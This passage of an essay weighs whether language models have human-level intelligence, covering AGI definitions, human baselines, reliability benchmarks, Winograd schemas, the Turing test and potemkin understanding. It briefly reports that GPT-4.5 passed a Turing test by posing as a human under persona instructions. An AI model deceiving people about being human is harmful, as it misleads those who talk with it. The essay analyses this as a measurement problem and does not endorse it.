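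A simple model shows how much correlation between abilities raises the chance that a person is above the median on all ten. In this model, a person's score on each ability is the sum of a general component *G*, which is the same for all ten, and a separate component *S* for that ability. All the components are independent and follow the same normal distribution around zero, which gives any two abilities a correlation of 0.5. The person is above the median on everything if each *S* is greater than −*G*, which means −*G* has to be the lowest of eleven numbers. Each of the eleven is equally likely to be the lowest, so the chance is one in 11.

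| Correlation between any two abilities | Share of people above the median on all ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | About 4% |
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | About 23% |
| 1 | 50% |

So most people fail to meet the bar even if abilities are strongly correlated. Some abilities may also trade off against each other. The psychologist Alison Gopnik gives the example of young children, who learn fast and flexibly but are poor at long-term planning.

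So a critic who says a model can't have human-level intelligence because it is below average at something is applying a standard that would exclude most people. The critic can fairly reply that people's weaknesses are usually mild. Someone with a below-average memory still remembers moving house last year, whereas a model may be unable to remember anything from one conversation to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as being good enough in every area, and warns that an extreme weakness in one area usually impairs a person badly.

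That suggests setting a low minimum for every ability instead of requiring the median. Suppose people pass if they are outside the bottom 2 per cent on each of the ten abilities. Even if the abilities were independent, about 82 per cent of people (0.98<sup>10</sup>) would pass. This standard describes what ordinary people have in common much better than the median does, and a model that is very weak in one ability would still fail it.

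### Whom the definitions name

Definitions of human-level AI differ in which people they use as the standard and in how many abilities they cover. Many are definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the breadth of human intelligence.

Philosophy Bear proposed a narrower standard in *Verbal parity*. In the original version, a machine has verbal parity if it can respond in writing to any written input as well as a human. This doesn't specify which human, and Philosophy Bear points out that only Tom Cruise can say what is in Tom Cruise's pocket. In the revised version, the machine must do better than 95 per cent of English speakers at any task presented in English. Philosophy Bear admits that this is still too vague to measure.

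The standard should also require the machine to do at least as well as 95 per cent of people at every task, rather than better than them, because nobody can beat 95 per cent of people at a task that nearly everyone does perfectly, or at pure guesswork such as saying what is in someone's pocket. Even then, the standard is extremely high. At most one person in 20 is in the top 5 per cent for any given task, and presumably nobody is for all of them, so a machine could use language better than almost everyone and still fall short of "parity".

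*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) defines levels of AI performance relative to people. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile, an "Expert" system at least the 90th and an "Exceptional" system at least the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English writing is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English.

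Leaving out people who lack the skill being tested matters more when the bar is near the middle than when it is near the top. Suppose a fifth of English speakers can't read well enough to attempt a written task. A model that beats half of all speakers beats only 37.5 per cent of those who can attempt the task, while a model that beats 95 per cent of all speakers beats nearly 94 per cent of that group.

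Morris and colleagues require Competent AGI to reach the median on most cognitive tasks, not all, because individual people are also uneven but still generally intelligent. But each skill has its own comparison group, so a system would have to match a typical translator at translation, a typical programmer at programming, and so on, a range of skills that hardly anyone has. The paper leaves open which tasks count and how many a system must pass.

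*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to match or exceed "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides intelligence into ten abilities, including memory, reasoning, vision and hearing, and gives each a tenth of the total score. On this scale, GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

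"Well-educated" already sets the bar above the average. US Census figures in *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) show that 37 per cent of Americans aged 25 or over had at least a bachelor's degree in 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues measure mastery rather than degrees, and say that a score of 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything they test. They chose abilities that are each common among well-educated people, but having all of them could be much less common. For example, if 90 per cent of well-educated people had mastered each of the ten abilities, and the abilities were independent, only 35 per cent would have mastered all ten.

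*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a whole distribution of people. A representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school would be tested with the same instructions and tools as the AI. The results would show where the system falls among those people on each of ten faculties. The paper describes what it would mean for a system to score above the median on all ten, and to reach the 99th percentile on all ten. At most one person in 100 could reach the 99th percentile on all ten, even if the same people excelled at every faculty.

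| Standard | Comparison group | Level required | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verbal parity*, revised | English speakers | Better than 95% | Any task in English |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent" | Adults who have the skill | At least the median | Most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Match or exceed | Ten abilities |
| Burnell and colleagues, two of their profiles | Adults with upper secondary education | Above the median, or 99th percentile | All ten faculties |

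Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, observes that "better than the average human" leaves unstated which people, which tasks and what conditions are meant. He tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held under definitions based on task performance, but not under those based on a psychological profile or on efficient learning. He did the scoring alone and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, but his example shows how two people can agree about what a system does and still disagree about whether it is human-level.

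Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in a *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, that it does. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, in Daily Nous, quotes their conclusion that artificial systems are generally intelligent "by reasonable standards". Someone who requires 99th-percentile performance on everything will disagree, but hardly any human would meet that standard either.

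### People whom the bar leaves out

We also say that people with below-average skills "understand" a language. On the imaginary test above, someone at the 10th percentile scores about 67 per cent, and we would normally still say that she understands the language. Anyone who thinks the same performance justifies the same verdict should therefore compare the model with her too, and it scores 21 points more. A sceptic can fairly answer that we credit her because of everything else she does with language, not because of her test score. That is a reason to compare the model with people like her more broadly, but not to raise the bar to the average.

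Philosophy Bear makes a related argument about general intelligence. Metaculus, a forecasting website, had set conditions for AGI that included learning a video game from the screen and, for a stronger version, assembling a model car. A program that handles only text would fail. Philosophy Bear replied with the case of Helen Keller, the American writer and activist who was deaf and blind:

1. Keller had general intelligence.
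2. She couldn't do tasks that require sight or hearing.
3. So general intelligence doesn't require the ability to do such tasks.

The argument is sound, and it applies to newer definitions too. A person who can neither see nor hear would score zero for vision and hearing on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, so their total could be at most 80 per cent. The real maximum would be lower, because some of the memory and speed tasks also use pictures or sounds. If Hendrycks and colleagues replied that their scale is meant to measure how closely a machine matches a typical well-educated adult, not to judge people, then a score below 100 per cent wouldn't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues are more careful, and note that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

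Philosophy Bear argued that a program combining the strengths of GPT-3 and PaLM would be an AGI if it could also keep learning from what it read. Such a program could make a reasonable attempt at almost anything a person could do through a text-only connection.

Ruling out one bad requirement doesn't show that text is enough, because a better definition might include Keller and exclude the program. Philosophy Bear accepts this and expects the matter to come down to a debate about definitions, but replies that what a problem is about matters more than its form. Someone can write out music as notation or describe a maze in words, so the range of text tasks is vast enough to count as general. Text is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, since most people who have ever lived could not read.

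The reply shows that text covers many subjects, but it doesn't rule out the better definition. Keller could feel her way through a maze, and she learned what "water" meant when her teacher spelled the word into one of her hands while water ran over the other. Philosophy Bear considers requiring at least one sense and calls it arbitrary. That seems right if understanding is an ability, unless lacking a sense affects what the program can do. But the requirement isn't arbitrary if understanding requires some contact with the world, because touch gave Keller contact that a program trained only on text would lack. Her case rules out a bar that requires sight or hearing, but it can't settle whether understanding requires contact with the world.

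The argument is also a problem for Philosophy Bear's requirement of continuous learning. One commenter pointed out that a person with amnesia presumably remains generally intelligent. If a bar mustn't exclude deaf and blind people, it shouldn't exclude people who can't form new memories of events either. Philosophy Bear could answer that people with amnesia can often still learn new skills. If that answer fails, the program would have qualified without continuous learning.

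## Which tasks set the bar, and whether it has been moved

Whether a machine counts as human-level can depend as much on the choice of tasks as on the people it is compared with. By 1956 a computer program was proving theorems in logic, which few adults can do, but no robot could safely cross a crowded room, which most adults can. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults at draughts or on intelligence tests, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Researchers call this Moravec's paradox.

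Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to get good at seeing and moving, so we do both without noticing the work. Abstract reasoning is recent and we are not very good at it, so it feels hard even when it takes little computation. If he was right, how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

Tasks that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, and vice versa, but there are exceptions. Some tasks are easy for both and others are hard for both, though people rarely remark on them. Conversation doesn't fit the pattern well either. Nearly everyone finds it easy, yet language models became fluent before robots could reliably clear a table.

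### A famous proof and a neon sign

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which he found with Anthropic's model Claude. The original hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites this proof alongside AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The paper then presents a task that several models got wrong, which is to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

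Researchers at Google built a test of 544 questions in 136 families, each consisting of an original question and three close variants. They wrote new questions that each required one basic skill, such as counting objects or following a formatting rule. Each question also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and so simple that a leading model's failure would look absurd.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Under a stricter measure, a model got credit for a family of four questions only if it answered each one correctly four times. The best five averaged 85.8 per cent, ranging from 80.5 to 92.4, and the weakest of the 18 scored 18.6.

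If a model has a chance *p*<sub>i</sub> of getting question *i* right on one try, its chance of getting all sixteen answers right is

$$p_1^4\,p_2^4\,p_3^4\,p_4^4$$

With a 97 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, that comes to only about 61 per cent. The models did much better than this, so they must have been highly reliable on most families of tasks and made most of their mistakes in a few.

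With four tries at each question, the best five models got every question right at least once. That suggests they had the ability but used it inconsistently. The evidence is weaker when the answer is a small number, because small numbers are easier to guess. A model that guessed right one time in three would succeed at least once in four tries about 80 per cent of the time.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that human raters averaged 90.8 per cent on a single attempt, below the best models. Completing a family requires answering every variant correctly, so if the variants are as hard as the questions the raters saw, an average rater could complete at most 90.8 per cent of the families. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 92.4 per cent of them. The raters may have been careless, but on these figures the average person doesn't outperform the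 best model even on a test of things people find easy.

This is more striking given how the researchers chose the questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and Faisal reports that at least three of four raters had answered each original question correctly. Both filters favour people. Suppose a person and a model each get 95 per cent of everyday questions right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the questions the model missed, the model scores 0 and the person about 95 per cent. Keeping only the questions the person missed reverses the result, and the questions about Moses and the Ark are a selection of this second kind.

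The filter Kelly and colleagues used was much milder than this. A question that each of the five models answered correctly 97 per cent of the time still had a 46 per cent chance of qualifying. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, used a stricter filter, rejecting any question that leading models could already answer. Tests like these are useful for finding out what models can't yet do, but a low score on them is weak evidence of how models compare with people overall.

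Such a gap can also close quickly. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning and trick questions, people averaged 83.7 per cent, though only nine took it. Its makers reported that people outscored every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9 per cent, but have since crossed out that claim.

About 73 per cent of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam were errors of visual perception. These included misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Pictures accompanied 58 per cent of the questions, so models went wrong at least about twice as often on those as on text-only questions. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text.

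These errors matter when a model has to read a dial or count stock, but they have much less bearing on the claim that models use language at least as well as ordinary people. A model that miscounts the steaming mugs in a photograph may still know what "mug" and "steaming" mean, just as a short-sighted person who makes the same mistake does.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against placing AI on a single scale of intelligence. They expect AI to combine superhuman abilities in some areas with subhuman ones in others. If so, an AI's failure seems absurd because of our expectations. We are astonished when a system that can help prove the Riemann hypothesis misreads a sign, because we have never met a person like that.

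### Fluent writing and a child's test of word endings

People also learn language skills in a fairly regular order. In 1958, the psychologist Jean Berko showed young children a drawing of a birdlike creature and told them it was a wug. She then showed them two and asked them to finish the sentence "There are two...". Most said "wugs". They had never heard the word before, so they must have known a rule for forming plurals. Children can usually apply this rule years before they can write a decent paragraph.

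The blogger nostalgebraist tried this sort of test on GPT-2 in 2019 and got equivocal results. But GPT-2 wrote fluent, grammatical English, and after further training on some of Vladimir Nabokov's books it produced passages that nostalgebraist thought worthy of him. Nostalgebraist concluded that a system can have advanced abilities without the basic ones, and that linguists who called this impossible should reconsider.

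One target of the essay was the psychologist Gary Marcus, who in 2001 had reviewed 21 neural networks that modelled only the English past tense. He argued that the successful ones applied general rules to symbols, sometimes without their designers realising it. In 2019, he criticised systems like GPT-2 for having no direct way to handle compositionality, the building of a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts.

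Nostalgebraist replied that linguists had learned something important from GPT-2 whether or not it has compositionality. If fluent writing requires compositionality, GPT-2 has it, even if nothing in its design looks like a rule. If GPT-2 doesn't have it, a system can write fluently without it, and most of what seems essential to language doesn't depend on compositionality.

The dilemma is sound, but it helps defenders of machine understanding less than it might seem to. If a system can write fluently without putting meanings together, its fluency is poor evidence that it understands. The essay also reported no scores for the wug test, and GPT-2's fluency had limits. When Constantin read its text about unicorns closely, she found that it gave them both one horn and four. An invented word may also be an unfair test, because the model receives it as an unfamiliar series of word pieces.

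About a year later, nostalgebraist withdrew part of the essay, now thinking it much less likely that GPT-2's design, the transformer, was specially suited to language. OpenAI research in 2020 had shown that transformers also worked well on images, video and mathematics, and suggested that an older design might have matched GPT-2 with enough data and computing power. Nostalgebraist also admitted overstating, perhaps because the irony was appealing, how closely modern networks followed what Marcus had wanted in 2001, but still held that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that leading researchers were ignoring it.

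The claim about running and walking still holds after these corrections. Failing an easy task counts against a harder ability only if the harder one depends on it. A reader who can't tell who kissed whom can't reliably summarise a story about a kiss, so that failure matters. Failing to form the plural of "wug" is weak evidence against the ability to write, because hardly any writing depends on it.

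### From chess to being human

Defenders of AI often complain that critics invent a harder test whenever a machine passes one. In 1965, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy and reported that a chess program had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later, a program written at MIT beat Dreyfus, who replied that he had only described the programs of the time. In 1968, the MIT computer scientist Seymour Papert accused him of judging machines against superhuman humans by treating limits that most people share as proof that a machine can't think. Buckner's "anthropofabulation" is a recent name for much the same error. Around 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler summarized the wider complaint by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet.

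Chess is the usual example. In 1958, the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. In 1979, Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

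Hofstadter had already changed his mind the year before, when Deep Blue won a single game against Kasparov. He said he used to believe chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He had a good reason for what looks like moving the bar, because his prediction about what a chess champion would have to be like had turned out to be false.

The complaint that critics keep moving the bar also tends to treat them as one person. If someone in 1958 thought that playing chess well would show a machine was intelligent, and someone else in 2026 thinks it doesn't, neither has changed their standard. To show that a bar has moved, we need a person or group who set it, saw a machine clear it, and then asked for more without giving an independent reason.

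The psychologists Santoro and Monin come closest to measuring the tendency in ordinary people. They first divided human traits into those that people think AI shares, such as logic, memory and language, and those they think it lacks, such as humour, beliefs and a personality. In four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, some read about advances in AI while others read about another topic or nothing. All then rated how essential various traits are to being human. Stanford's business school, where Monin teaches, reports that about 800 people in the main experiment read either "The Artificial Intelligence Revolution" or an article about the remarkable attributes of trees.

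People who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits as more essential than other participants did. They didn't rate the shared traits, such as logic and language, as less essential. These results are some evidence that people add requirements when they think about machines, but no evidence that they drop requirements machines have already met.

The participants were also asked about being human, which is different from being intelligent or understanding a sentence. They didn't judge any machine, before or after reading. Santoro and Monin note that they ran the studies before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and they wonder whether people who now use such tools every day would react the same way.

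### Telling a better test from a higher bar

Sceptics reply that some tests deserved to go, because machines could pass them by a shortcut. A shortcut is a way of getting the answers without the ability that the test is supposed to measure. The reply is fair if the shortcut is real, but anyone can say "shortcut" after losing an argument. Four checks help to tell the difference:

- Did anyone point out the weakness before a machine passed?
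- Can someone show that the shortcut works, ideally with a system that plainly lacks the ability?
- Does the replacement test the same ability, and do ordinary people pass it?
- Have the critics said what result on the replacement would change their minds?

Winograd schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it would mean the demonstrators if "feared" were changed to "advocated". In 2012, Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed a test made up of pairs of sentences like these, as an alternative to Turing's. They wanted questions that adults would find easy, and that wouldn't become much easier with access to a huge amount of text.

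The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58 per cent right. By 2019, the best models, which had learned from a huge amount of text, got about 90 per cent on a standard set of 273 questions. One response was that the questions were faulty. Trichelair and colleagues had already shown in 2018 that word associations gave away the answers to 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and something needs to be "repaired", a word that goes naturally with "roof".

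That complaint was specific and came before the models passed, but it explains only part of their success. A model that got 90 per cent right overall, including all 37 faulty questions, must still have got about 89 per cent of the others right. Subtler associations probably helped with some of those, since models did much worse when they had to get both versions of a sentence right, as in the follow-up Mitchell cited.

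In 2019, Sakaguchi and colleagues released WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 similar problems. They used a program to filter out questions that could be answered from word associations alone. People scored 94 per cent and the best model scored 79. WinoGrande was a fair replacement because it tested the same ability and people still found it easy. In 2022, a Google model scored 96 per cent after training on WinoGrande's training examples.

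A sceptic could object that the human volunteers had no such practice, which would be a good reason to run another test with equal practice. It would be much harder to justify claiming, only at that point, that working out pronouns had never had anything to do with understanding. A sceptic who had used the schemas as evidence against models would be moving the bar by saying this, though one who had always said it could fairly repeat it.

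The Turing test gives a different result. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. The best program was GPT-4.5, instructed to behave like an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Johnson reports for the University of California that interrogators judged it to be human 73 per cent of the time, so they picked the real person only 27 per cent of the time, far below Turing's limit of 70 per cent.

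Without the instructions to adopt a character, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human only 36 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for ELIZA, the 1960s program, and 21 per cent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o could summarise a novel or translate a letter, and ELIZA could do neither. A test that scores them about the same is a poor measure of how well a system uses language, at least at the bottom of the range. An instruction to use slang can't have doubled GPT-4.5's ability to understand English, so much of the difference between its scores with and without the character must be due to acting.

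Critics had made this point long before any program won. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern complained in 2012 that Turing's test required deception. In 2014, the chatbot Eugene Goostman persuaded a third of the judges at a London event that it was human by posing as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its bad English and its ignorance. So someone who doubts that a five-minute chat can show understanding isn't moving the bar. By the same reasoning, a model doesn't show a lack of understanding when interrogators spot it because it is too polite or knows too much.

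The result also makes it hard to treat passing as a requirement for understanding. The people who competed with GPT-4.5 lost nearly three times out of four, yet nobody concludes that they didn't understand the conversation.

| Check | Winograd schemas | Five-minute Turing test |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness pointed out in advance? | Yes, in 2018 | Yes, well before 2025 |
| Shortcut shown to work? | On some questions | Yes, a change of character doubled GPT-4.5's score |
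| Fair replacement? | Yes, WinoGrande, on which people score 94% | A longer test with more careful judges |
| Pass mark agreed in advance? | Seldom | In at least one case |

In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and they agreed in writing on what would count as passing. Three judges interview a machine and three people for two hours each, and the machine must convince at least two judges that it is human. The written rules make it hard for either man to claim later that he meant something else.

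### The claim that human-level intelligence is already here

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks try to keep the bar fixed. They start from the fact that we credit other people with general intelligence without looking inside their heads, and ask what language models would have to do for us to credit them with it too.

According to Johnson, they first remove several requirements that no person meets or needs to meet. General intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every task, a humanlike way of thinking, or abilities beyond any human's. They then describe three levels of evidence. The first, basic literacy and adequate conversation, is roughly what it takes to pass a Turing test. The second includes gold medals at international olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and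 practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They hold that leading models have reached the first two levels, and that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

The four authors also argue that many objections confuse intelligence with something else. Daily Nous reports their view that a model can be intelligent even if it has false "memories", as people do, and that an oracle could be intelligent even if it answered only when spoken to. They respond to the objection that models need too many examples by arguing that a chess master is no less skilled for having taken ten years to learn instead of one. They respond to the objection that models have no bodies by arguing that people would attribute intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio.

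Commenters at Daily Nous found weaknesses in several of these replies. Daniel Story noticed that the commentary calls it anthropocentric to require tasks that involve movement, even though its own definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, already takes human abilities as the standard. Will Conner objected that the alien example may show that a being can be intelligent without a body, but not that it can be *generally* intelligent. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

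Story's objection shows that defenders can move the bar too, by lowering it. The commentary could avoid this by limiting its claim from the start to tasks a person could do through text or speech. Its conclusion would then be much better supported and would fit the claim that models use language at least as well as ordinary people, but it would no longer cover everything people usually mean by human-level intelligence.

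In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Marcus challenges the evidence instead. With Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, he argues that the commentary confuses high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. Their preprint, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence*, accepts that models have solved some open mathematical problems but denies that this establishes general intelligence.

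It is reasonable to worry that models succeed on published tests only because the questions are familiar, although unsolved problems are hard to game, since there is no answer to copy. Humanity's First Exam gives better evidence about whether models are flexible, because it includes close variants of questions and keeps most of its questions private. The best models' errors on this exam show that their abilities have gaps, but not that those abilities are limited to familiar questions.

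Nostalgebraist suspected that Marcus would keep his view whatever networks achieved. But Marcus has said in advance what would change his mind. In 2022, he offered to bet that by 2029 no AI would manage three of five tasks:

1. Follow a film and say what is going on.
2. Answer questions about a novel.
3. Cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.
4. Write more than 10,000 lines of code without bugs.
5. Translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

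An ordinary person could probably do the first three and hardly anyone could do all five, so the bar is high but not superhuman.

Other critics reject the inference from behaviour to intelligence altogether. Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the commentary's argument to functionalism, the theory that having a mind depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. Catholic World Report's *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* separates what intelligence is from how we detect it, and argues that we have to answer both questions before we can say that AI is intelligent. The distinction is useful, but we detect intelligence in other people every day without an agreed theory of what it is, so anyone who demands a theory only for machines needs to give a reason.

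The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued at Daily Nous that when we judge other people to be intelligent, we rely on both their behaviour and our knowledge that they have human brains and no hidden help. He compared this with recognising fruit in a shop. A quick look is normally enough, but not for someone who knows that manufacturers have been filling the shelves with good imitations. On this view, it isn't bias to ask more of a machine than of a person, since we know different things about them.

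Maudlin is right that such knowledge can matter, but a shopper who suspects an imitation can cut the fruit open and would have to accept the result. In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) sets a much harder condition for establishing general intelligence in a machine, which is that it must behave in ways its known mechanism can't fully explain. Vannacci argues that we can already sufficiently explain what models do by the fact that developers optimise them to predict tokens, whereas we have no such explanation of human thought.

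Presumably no physical system could meet that condition once we understood it well enough. If neuroscientists one day explained exactly how a brain produces speech, we would not conclude that the speaker had never understood a word. Knowing a network's training objective also doesn't tell us how the trained network gets its answers, as researchers discovered when they took apart the network that added by rotating angles. If we raise the bar for a system as we learn how it works, people still clear it only because we know so little about the brain.

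## Whether the same score can mean different things in a person and a machine

A bar exam tests whether would-be lawyers can recall legal rules and apply them to written problems. It barely tests whether they can calm a frightened client, notice what a witness leaves out or keep track of a case for two years. Examiners can accept this gap because people who have the tested skills usually have the others too, or can at least learn them. A language model that passes has the skills the exam samples, but the exam can't show whether those skills go together with the others in models as they usually do in people.

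Test validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure in the population that takes it. The population matters even when everyone is human. A hard English vocabulary test gives a rough idea of how well native speakers reason, because people who reason well tend to pick up more words. But if a native speaker and someone who moved from Korea last year both score 40 per cent, their scores don't show that they reason equally well.

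The same score on one test doesn't always justify the same verdict on a person and a machine when the verdict covers much more than the test does. Treating the two alike is more plausible as a default. Anyone who interprets the same score differently then has to say which link between the score and the verdict fails in the machine, and why.

Researchers can sometimes show this directly. In *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, Ananya describes how Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered Winograd schemas, the pronoun puzzles, until they no longer made sense. Understanding could not help with the altered puzzles, but RoBERTa, an early language model, still picked the expected answer at least 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. So part of its score on the normal puzzles probably came from word associations too.

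### Misreadings that people don't have

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turned this worry into a formal argument. They treat a concept as a rule that sorts pieces of text into valid and invalid examples. An interpretation of the concept is any function

$$f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ contains all the relevant pieces of text and 1 means "valid". One interpretation, $f^*$, is correct. The set $\mathcal{F}_h$ contains every interpretation that people might have, including the wrong ones. It is small, because people misunderstand things in a limited number of predictable ways.

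That is why short exams work. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of questions that only a correct human reader answers fully:

$$f\in\mathcal{F}_h\ \text{ and }\ f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{ for all } x\in S\quad\Rightarrow\quad f=f^*$$

Suppose that a haiku is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and that people misunderstand the concept in only three ways. A teacher shows them two poems that don't mention a frog and asks whether each is a haiku.

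| What the reader takes a haiku to be | Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Lines of 7, 5 and 5 syllables |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | No | No |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | Yes | No |
| Any poem of 17 syllables | No | Yes |
| Any poem of three lines | Yes | Yes |
| Any poem about a frog | No | No |

Of the readings people hold, only the correct one gives "no" to both questions, so the two questions form a keystone set. The frog reading also gives "no" to both, although it would count a limerick about a frog as a haiku. Teachers can ignore that reading because no person holds it. If a machine might hold it, two right answers don't show that the machine understands what a haiku is. When right answers rest on a reading no person would hold, Mancoridis and colleagues call it potemkin understanding. The name comes from the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly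 built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" claims that tests designed for people are valid for models only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. This is stronger than what the paper proves. Its argument relies on keystone questions, a set that people answer entirely correctly only if they understand the concept. The tests are valid if models have only human misunderstandings, but they could also be valid if models had many strange ones, as long as each caused a wrong answer to at least one keystone question. A critic therefore has to find a model that answers every keystone question correctly and still misunderstands the concept, not just one that makes unusual mistakes.

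Mancoridis and colleagues looked for such cases in seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. They chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and used the definition of each concept as its keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, it then had to use the concept by judging examples, producing examples that met certain conditions, and editing a text so that it did or didn't fit the concept.

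The models failed 40 per cent of the time both at producing examples and at editing. They misjudged about 28 per cent of the examples they were asked to judge. The reported rate is 0.55 because the researchers doubled the figure so that 1 would mean guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly answered that the word didn't rhyme.

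The researchers also asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked them whether it was an example. The two responses conflicted about 11 per cent of the time overall, but the rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 2 per cent for o3-mini, a reasoning model. In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and marked the answers. About 31 per cent of the marks were not what they should have been.

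The researchers call this second figure, which they report as 0.62 after doubling, a lower bound on misunderstanding. Each conflict means that either the answer or the marking is wrong, and a model that wrongly approves a bad answer adds nothing to the count. In one example, Claude wrote a question about two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers and correctly answered that they would be third cousins, but then marked that answer wrong. This is certainly an error, but it doesn't show that Claude misunderstands what cousins are, since people who understand that perfectly well also lose count of generations.

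### People who can define what they cannot use

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, as many physics students do with Newton's third law. So a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people, and a model that defines a concept but can't apply it may just be failing as a student does.

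Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this. They simulated a stricter keystone that required several correct judgements as well as the definition, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on ten further questions. The choice of keystone is therefore less likely to explain the result.

The researchers give examples of mistakes that they think people who understand the concept would not make, but these examples don't make up for the lack of a human baseline. The argument is close to circular, since we would probably decide that anyone who made those mistakes didn't understand. We need to know how often people who give a correct definition then fail the same tasks. The LessWrong post's guess of less than 20 to 30 per cent seems reasonable, but nobody in this dispute has measured it.

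The post also objects that doubling the error rates makes them look worse, so it halves them all. That goes too far, because Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled only the rates for judging examples in that part of the study, so the 40 per cent figures are probably ordinary error rates.

The formal definition also leaves no room for slips. By this definition, someone who knows exactly what a haiku is but miscounts the syllables in one line has misinterpreted the concept. Models may have particular trouble with rhymes and syllables because they receive text as tokens rather than sound, which is arguably an auxiliary factor. This explanation doesn't apply to the concepts from game theory.

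The models in that study are now outdated, but newer ones are still uneven. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models on 491 concepts, using a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect self-consistency. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 at recognising its own examples of a concept. It scored 0.13, not clearly better than chance, at rewriting a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became correct and then solving it.

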